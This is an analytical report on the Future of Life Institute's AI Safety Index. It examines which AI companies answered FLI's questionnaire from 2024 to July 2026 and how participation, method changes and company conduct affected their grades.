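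Anthropic's grade for Governance & Accountability fell from an A- to a B-, even though the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised it for sharing more about its whistleblowing policy. The most likely reason is that FLI moved the indicator on lobbying and AI legislation from this domain to Information Sharing. FLI says the experts gave lobbying significant weight in the summer. They noted Anthropic's partial support for a Californian AI safety bill and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against such laws. Moving the indicator should have lowered Anthropic's Governance score and raised the other three companies' scores, which is what happened.

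FLI made other changes between the editions. It enlarged the panel from six experts to eight, adding Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It added three indicators to Information Sharing and replaced two tests in Current Harms with a new set of benchmarks. It also rewrote the definitions of the letter grades for Governance & Accountability.

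The new background material on Chinese regulation may explain much of DeepSeek's rise. The Future of Life Institute told the experts in the winter that Chinese law requires companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, and the experts counted this as a form of transparency. They also commended DeepSeek for helping to draft a national standard. The regulatory material probably helped Z.ai too, so it is harder to attribute Z.ai's improvement to its answers.

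Some companies had also changed what they do. Google DeepMind published a new version of its safety framework in September 2025, and its Safety Frameworks score rose from 1.50 to 2.45, its largest gain in any domain. The company had left the questions about its framework blank. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October that one expert called "far better than expected". FLI learned between the editions that in May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose.

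## Participation from the 2024 edition to July 2026

The share of graded companies that answered the questionnaire rose from 33% in 2024 to 63% in Winter 2025, then fell to 56% in July 2026. Only Z.ai has answered every time.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Answered | Answered | Not answered |
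| OpenAI | Not answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic | Not answered (sent links) | Not answered | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Not answered (sent links) | Not answered | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Not answered (sent links) | Not answered | Not answered | Answered |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | Not answered | Not answered |
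| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | Not answered |
| **Rate, all graded companies** | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| **Rate, the six companies graded every time** | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

OpenAI responded for the first time in Summer 2025, bringing the total to three companies, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind raised it to five in the winter. The total stayed at five in July 2026 because Meta replaced xAI. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as a respondent for the first time in that edition and notes that xAI had never before failed to submit. DeepSeek has not answered in any of the three editions that graded it.

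### The effect of a changing list

The response rate fell from 63% to 56% because FLI added the French developer Mistral in July 2026, and Mistral did not answer. Among the eight companies from the winter edition, the rate was still 63%. FLI added Mistral to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

FLI also kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company had no model in the top ten when FLI made its selection. Without DeepSeek, the overall rate would have been five of eight, the same as in the winter.

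The same problem hides part of the earlier rise. The three companies that FLI has added since 2024 have had six chances between them to answer and never have, so each addition lowered the overall rate. Among the six companies graded every time, participation rose from 33% to 83% and then stayed there. The rate for these six better measures whether the same companies have become more willing to answer. The overall rate is still useful for showing the share of graded companies for which readers have any answers.

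### The 2024 questionnaire

The first questionnaire was much longer than the Winter 2025 one, which had 34 questions. For the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent six companies 85 questions in seven categories: cybersecurity, governance, transparency, risk assessment, risk mitigation, current harms and existential safety. FLI asked for some figures that companies rarely publish, such as the annual budget for hiring outsiders to attack the company's own computer systems. Only two of the questions were about whistleblowing, compared with 16 in Winter 2025.

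Zhipu AI and xAI filled in the form. OpenAI declined to share any information. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to public documents, which FLI did not count as answering, although Google DeepMind had sorted its links by FLI's categories. When Anthropic returned the form in Winter 2025, it also relied heavily on links, but it added unpublished details about its whistleblowing policy. Its change from "not answered" to "answered" therefore looks larger in the table than it was.

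xAI's answers were strikingly informal. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, appears to have written at least some of them himself. FLI asked whether an internal audit team checks the company's risk management, and the reply began "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". On whether an internal body reviews decisions to release powerful models, xAI wrote "Not E's style", presumably meaning Elon Musk. It reported having no cybersecurity experts in February 2024 and no safety team yet, though it was starting interviews. A company that wanted only to look good would hardly have sent these answers.

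Zhipu AI gave more figures but repeatedly wrote "Not convenient to disclose", for example about its board's powers. It said 50 people worked on safety, 48 of them on controlling the content its models produce. The lower figure it gave in Winter 2025, 20 to 30, may reflect a narrower definition of safety work rather than a smaller team.

Zhipu AI also disclosed less about whistleblowing in Winter 2025 than in 2024, though the table marks it as a respondent both times. In 2024 it told the Future of Life Institute that it worked with an outside firm on whistleblower protection and that current and former staff could raise concerns anonymously. It did not tick the box for a comprehensive policy. In Winter 2025 it preferred not to answer any questions on the subject.

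Neither company answered the question about whether it would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high, and what probability of catastrophe it would accept before pausing.

FLI penalised non-participation more directly in 2024 than it has since. It subtracted a fixed amount from a non-participating company's score in Transparency & Communication, the domain now called Information Sharing, and told the experts to ignore participation when they graded. In the report, FLI calls the deduction "one grade step" in one place and "one grade point" in another. It was probably a full point, because FLI also describes a bonus it considered for smaller companies as both a third of a grade step and a third of a point.

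If so, the deduction determined which companies scored highest in that domain. xAI scored 2.23 and Zhipu AI 2.17, ahead of Anthropic's 1.63, but Anthropic would have scored 2.63 without the deduction. Losing a full point in one domain lowers the overall score by 0.17, about two and a half times the hypothetical credit of 0.07 for returning the form in Winter 2025. From Summer 2025 onwards, the index treated participation as an ordinary indicator instead.

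### Changes to the questions since 2024

The Future of Life Institute cut the questionnaire to 34 questions for Summer 2025. It removed the cybersecurity section and most of the questions about existential safety, so most of the later answers cannot be compared with those from 2024.

The shorter form may have helped persuade OpenAI, which had refused in 2024 but answered in the summer. It cannot explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering in the winter, because both had ignored nearly the same form a few months earlier. Extra time cannot explain it either, because FLI allowed 20 days in the summer and 18 in the winter.

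Summer and Winter 2025 are the easiest editions to compare, although their questionnaires may differ slightly. FLI's table of contents lists 15 whistleblowing questions for the summer, while the winter form has 16. FLI's totals are also inconsistent, since it counts 35 questions in July 2026 but the four parts add up to 34.

For July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) revised two questions on external testing. Previously, a company could list an outside tester without saying whether it was independent. FLI now asks about each tester's financial ties to the company, any role in the company's governance, and how far the tester depends on the company for business. The experts criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for paying outside testers, which they thought limited the testers' independence.

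In the winter edition, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all answered the important question of whether outside tests came before or after wide internal use of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, only OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026, and it again said that the tests finished after a period of broad internal use. The response rate does not show this decline because the number of respondents was the same in both editions.

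Anthropic told FLI in the winter that it expected to share more about its whistleblowing policy, and by July 2026 it had published one. OpenAI was the only other company among the nine with a published policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks. The questionnaire covers both. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risks when it uses models internally, but companies send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state rather than the public. The law protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous reporting channel, but it does not require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Much of the questionnaire's largest part therefore still depends on voluntary disclosure.

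### Reasons for starting and stopping

Neither FLI's July 2026 report nor Axios includes an explanation from Meta for starting to answer the questionnaire or from xAI for stopping. The FLI experts noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which may also have made it more willing to answer.

Lack of time is unlikely to explain why xAI did not respond. FLI sent the questionnaire on 20 April 2026 and collected evidence until 3 June, so companies may have had up to six weeks. xAI had also answered similar questions twice before. The personal tone of its 2024 answers suggests that its participation may have depended on particular people, but there is no direct evidence that the people involved changed.

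Mistral did not say why it had not answered, but it told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. A company could object to the grading on these grounds and still answer the questionnaire. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the higher participation since the first edition "shows that they care". None of the companies has confirmed his interpretation.

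### Grades in July 2026

In the July 2026 edition, Meta answered the questionnaire for the first time and xAI skipped it for the first time. Meta's overall score rose by 0.22 from Winter 2025, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. xAI's score fell by 0.52, and it dropped from fourth to seventh. These changes are what one would expect if answering improved grades, but the results of the other low-scoring companies make that less clear. The table compares the two editions.

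| | Meta (started) | xAI (stopped) | Z.ai (answered both) | DeepSeek (answered neither) | Alibaba Cloud (answered neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.10 → 1.32 | 1.17 → 0.65 | 1.12 → 0.88 | 1.02 → 0.47 | 0.98 → 0.87 |
| Overall grade | D → D+ | D → F | D → D- | D → F | D- → D- |
| Risk Assessment | D → D+ | D → D- | D+ → F | D → F | D → F |
| Current Harms | D+ → D- | F → F | D → C- | D+ → D- | D+ → C- |
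| Safety Frameworks | D+ → C- | D+ → D | D- → D- | F → F | F → D- |
| Existential Safety | F → F | F → F | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance & Accountability | D → D+ | D → F | D → F | D → F | D+ → D- |
| Information Sharing | D- → D+ | C → D | C- → D | C- → D- | D+ → D |

DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, although DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire for either edition. Z.ai answered both times, and its score still fell by 0.24. The top three companies' scores barely changed, with Anthropic at 2.66, OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Meta was the only one of the eight companies in both editions whose score rose. Its rise is therefore more unusual than xAI's fall, which was part of a wider decline among the weaker companies.

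The Future of Life Institute (FLI) attributes Meta's better grades mostly to its conduct. Meta had run more internal and external tests, and its updated safety framework had "strong threat modeling", meaning that Meta had worked out in detail how its models could cause harm. The questionnaire may have helped in Governance & Accountability, where FLI says that Meta and Google DeepMind shared details of their whistleblowing policies through the form or had made related rules public. But the experts also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Its grade for Current Harms fell because of its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding.

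The experts pointed to "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also criticised xAI for not stating in its framework who makes safety decisions, and cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Answering the questionnaire might have changed that last judgment, but xAI had skipped the questions about safety teams even when it returned the form in the winter.

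The missing questionnaire is not among these reasons, though the experts could still count it when grading Information Sharing. FLI's letter grades can be used to estimate a range for that domain's effect on the overall scores. Meta's Information Sharing score rose from 0.85 to between 1.30 and 1.70, which added 0.08 to 0.14 to its overall score. xAI's fell from 2.20 to between 1.00 and 1.30, which lowered its overall score by 0.15 to 0.20. Information Sharing could therefore account for more than half of Meta's gain, but most of xAI's decline came from other domains.

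Returning the form can explain only part of those changes. Under the same equal-weight assumption as for the winter, it would raise a company's overall score by at most 0.07. Meta would have scored about 1.25 without that credit, a D instead of a D+, and xAI would have scored about 0.72 with it, a D- instead of an F. Meta would still have come fourth and xAI seventh.

All five respondents again scored higher than every non-respondent, but by an even smaller margin than in the winter. The lowest-scoring respondent, Z.ai, received 0.88, and the highest-scoring non-respondent, Alibaba Cloud, received 0.87.
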